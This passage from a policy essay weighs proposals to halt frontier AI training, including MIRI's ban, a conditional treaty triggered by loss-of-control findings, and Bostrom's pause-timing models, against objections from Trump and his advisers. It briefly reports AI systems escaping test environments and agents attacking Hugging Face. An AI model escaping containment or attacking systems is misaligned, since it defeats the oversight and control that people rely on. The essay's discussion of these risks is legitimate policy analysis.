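| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

A halt is least useful if research makes almost no progress during it, so a pause advocate who says that alignment is extremely hard has to explain what it would achieve. MIRI answers that a halt of decades would give researchers time to find new methods.

The model exaggerates the harm of waiting because it assumes too high a death rate. A rate of 1/40 a year would mean 200 million deaths a year among eight billion people, but 170,000 deaths a day is only about 62 million a year, or 0.8%. With 0.8% in the formula, the eight-month delay in the table becomes about eleven years. The true delay would be somewhat shorter, because the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age, but the correction is still big enough to turn a case for hurrying into a case for a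 long wait.

Bostrom's more detailed model separates the years before powerful AI exists from the period just after. He expects safety research to make moderate progress in the first period, then very fast progress for weeks or months once researchers can study the real system, and fairly fast progress for about another year. A pause therefore helps most after the system exists but before its full release. In many of his scenarios, the best pause lasts between a few months and a few years.

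This supports the conditional treaty's late timing, but the fast progress Bostrom describes requires someone to build the dangerous system and study it safely, and MIRI wants to stop before anyone builds it. July's escapes from OpenAI's test environments give some reason to doubt that a company could contain a far more capable system for a year.

Bostrom also models decisions that depend on test results. In his model, the system's risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, which averages 50%, and the chance of failing a test equals the risk. Leaving aside any safety work between tests, one pass lowers the average risk to about 20% and a second lowers it to 12%, while a failure on the first test raises it to 80%. He concludes that the best policy responds to evidence and doesn't fix a launch date in advance. A conditional treaty follows the same logic, but its supporters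 want far more safety. After two passes, the risk in his model is still thousands of times the yearly limit in the TIME essay.

He also lists ways a pause could backfire. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it matters. Work could move to the military or to less careful countries. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, causing a dangerous leap in AI capabilities when it ends. A short pause could also become a permanent ban. An unconditional halt runs a greater risk of coming too early or becoming permanent. A conditional halt runs a greater risk of a leap, because MIRI's draft for an unconditional halt also restricts research and chips.

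Bostrom is open to some halts. He thinks that if American and Chinese projects were about equally advanced as dangerous systems approached, both countries might suspend large training runs for a fixed period, while inspectors checked that their biggest AI centres were idle. This is close to a conditional treaty, except that neither country would have committed to it in advance.

His results shouldn't settle the question, because he counts only the interests of people alive today. In a foreword to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says that which timeline is best overall also depends on other important factors. For someone who also cares about all the people who might live later, extinction would be a far greater loss, and there is much less reason to hurry. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the position he finds in the paper "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

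### "It's a hoax"

The most important opponent of a halt is Donald Trump. Garekar reports that in September 2026 he called the fears behind calls for an AI slowdown "a hoax" and said robots would not take over the world. Later that month he compared these fears to warnings about global warming and said the people raising them wanted to stop American progress, according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also calls the risks overblown, though his company makes its money from the chips that a halt would idle.

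By November, Trump's tone was a little softer. He told Asian and Pacific leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). Gold (2026) notes in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that Trump's wish to leave AI as it is contrasts even with Xi's position.

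Trump's comparison with global warming is weak, because climate scientists never predicted that warming would kill everyone by 2026. A better argument for doubting the danger from AI is that nobody has ever observed a permanent loss of control, the worrying results come mostly from artificial tests, and people stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face. This argument is close to LeCun's old comparison with turbojets.

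A supporter of the conditional treaty can accept all this and reply that a good trigger should never halt training if the danger isn't real. Supporters of an immediate ban can't offer sceptics that assurance, because a ban stops training whether or not the danger is real.

The sceptic can answer that officials could trigger a halt even if AI is perfectly safe. An official who lets a disaster happen will take the blame, while nobody will notice the medicines that a needless halt delayed. Testers who have spent years looking for danger may also be too ready to find it.

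This is a strong reply for anyone who is nearly certain there is no danger. In the earlier example, halting means a loss of 100 but averts a loss of 500. Someone who puts the danger at 0.1% should then reject the treaty if the chance of a false alarm over its whole life is above 0.4%. With five institutes voting by majority, the chance would exceed 0.4% after they tested a single safe model. If the possible loss were 10,000, the same person could accept a false-alarm rate of almost 10%. The contingency argument therefore works only on sceptics who accept that the loss could be enormous or who trust the trigger.

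To reassure sceptics, negotiators could make a finding of loss-of-control risk lapse after 60 days unless the institutes repeated the result, or they could let each sceptical government choose one institute that would have to agree with the finding. Either rule would reduce false alarms but let through more real dangers, so anything that wins over sceptics will tend to lose supporters of an immediate halt.

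### Who would control the power to stop training

David Sacks, the investor who was Trump's AI adviser, said Amodei's call for a slowdown suggested "regulatory capture", according to Garekar. He meant that leading companies want rules that hold back newer rivals. Trump raised nearly the opposite objection, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them to "oblivion and bankruptcy".

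They may have had different rules in mind. Expensive paperwork hurts small companies most, while a long halt would hurt those that had borrowed heavily to train the next model. But a halt could favour the leader. If a company in Arden has just released the best model when all large training runs stop, its product stays the best on the market until the halt ends. That company might welcome a finding based on someone else's model, which is another reason to keep companies out of the vote and to publish the evidence.

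Governments could also abuse the power to enforce a halt. Bostrom warns that an apparatus strong enough to enforce a pause could push the world towards totalitarianism. Scher and colleagues admit that their plan to track chips and researchers carries some of this risk. They think the present course is worse, because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. A conditional treaty would need less intrusion than their ban until loss-of-control risk was found, and perhaps nearly as much afterwards.

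The June 2026 order against Anthropic showed that the US government can already use broad powers against an AI company without an AI safety law. A treaty with a defined trigger, a right of appeal and a condition for lifting the halt could limit that discretion. But it would extend those powers to training and give foreign institutes a role in using them.

Sacks would leave the decision to each company. He wrote that if their unreleased models are frightening enough, companies should slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He added that a company whose product enabled a damaging cyberattack would face huge legal claims. Bostrom also sees advantages in the leading developer using some of its lead to work on safety, because this needs no new regulator and the slowdown ends automatically when a rival catches up.

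The weakness of pausing alone is that rivals could soon catch up. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a pause by the United States alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If safety work takes longer than that, the leader has to give up either its lead or its precautions. Legal claims are a useful deterrent against a cyberattack, but they do little to deter a company that expects a disaster nobody survives, or that doesn't believe one is possible.

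### Rivals and lost benefits

Trump's main argument is about China. He says "Whoever wins AI, wins," and claims that the United States leads by a lot. When asked about cooperation in September, he said that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*). On this view, inspections would hurt the United States even if China kept every promise, because inspectors would see how American companies work.

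The usual objection to a halt is that China would cheat, and Bostrom also thinks some parties to a pause might move their work into secret programmes. Pause advocates and supporters of a conditional treaty both propose to address this by counting chips and inspecting data centres. Neither group can guarantee that this would work when a breakthrough looks close and the incentive to cheat is greatest.

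The conditional treaty protects the American lead better than MIRI's draft, because the United States would keep its advantage until there is a finding of loss-of-control risk instead of giving it up at the start. A verified halt would also stop China from catching up through larger training runs, though Chinese researchers could still improve their algorithms. This should appeal to a leader who fears losing the race, but perhaps not to one who expects to win it soon.

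The remaining objection is that a halt delays benefits. At 170,000 deaths a day, a six-month delay to a technology that would prevent every death would result in about 31 million deaths, or roughly 0.4% of the world's population. If each life counts equally, a six-month halt is still worthwhile for people alive today as long as it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.4 percentage points. The 31 million is an upper limit, because no technology would end all deaths on the day it arrived. It does not include ordinary economic losses.

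A conditional treaty delays the benefits of more advanced AI only if the trigger fires, while a ban delays them from the start. MIRI's side replies that most of the foreseeable benefits don't require superintelligence, and that MIRI's draft allows narrower systems for medicine. Bostrom would object that these systems may not be enough to defeat ageing.

### Facts and values

The three positions disagree about several facts:

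| Question | Halt now | Conditional treaty | No halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can tests reveal the danger in time? | Too unreliably | Yes, if the trigger is low enough | There is probably nothing to reveal |
| Does waiting make a halt harder? | Yes, every year | Yes, but inspections can limit the problem | It doesn't matter, since no halt is needed |
| Will officials use the power honestly? | The race is the greater danger | Mostly, under good rules | No |
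| Can rivals check each other? | Yes, especially if they start soon | Yes, if they prepare | Not well enough |

Better evidence could narrow these disagreements, and gathering it doesn't require a halt. Trials on models with known abilities would show how often the institutes miss a danger or raise a false alarm, and a trial of the chip register would show how many chips go unregistered. But a model built to be dangerous for a test may behave differently from one that becomes dangerous by accident, so some disagreement about the miss rate would remain.

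Other disagreements are about values. Anews' *US totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence* (2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, telling the UN Security Council that the American people's representatives would make rules for Americans, and that other countries should do the same. He also said that a "global regulator" would not secure a prosperous future, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. Anyone who agrees could object to the treaty even if the institutes were never wrong. Having an American official confirm each finding would address only part of this objection.

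Who bears the burden of proof also depends partly on values. MIRI thinks that developers have no right to expose everyone to a 10% chance of extinction without their consent. Bostrom replies that everyone now alive is already going to die, and that refusing the technology also exposes people to a risk they didn't choose. More research could change the 10% estimate, but it can't determine how much weight to give to people who haven't been born.

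Even people who consider only the interests of those now alive may disagree about when superintelligence should arrive. Bostrom points out that the old and the sick have more reason to want it soon, because they may not survive a delay, while the young and healthy can wait for it to become safer. An 80-year-old with heart disease and his 20-year-old granddaughter could agree on every probability in this debate and still vote differently on a ten-year halt.
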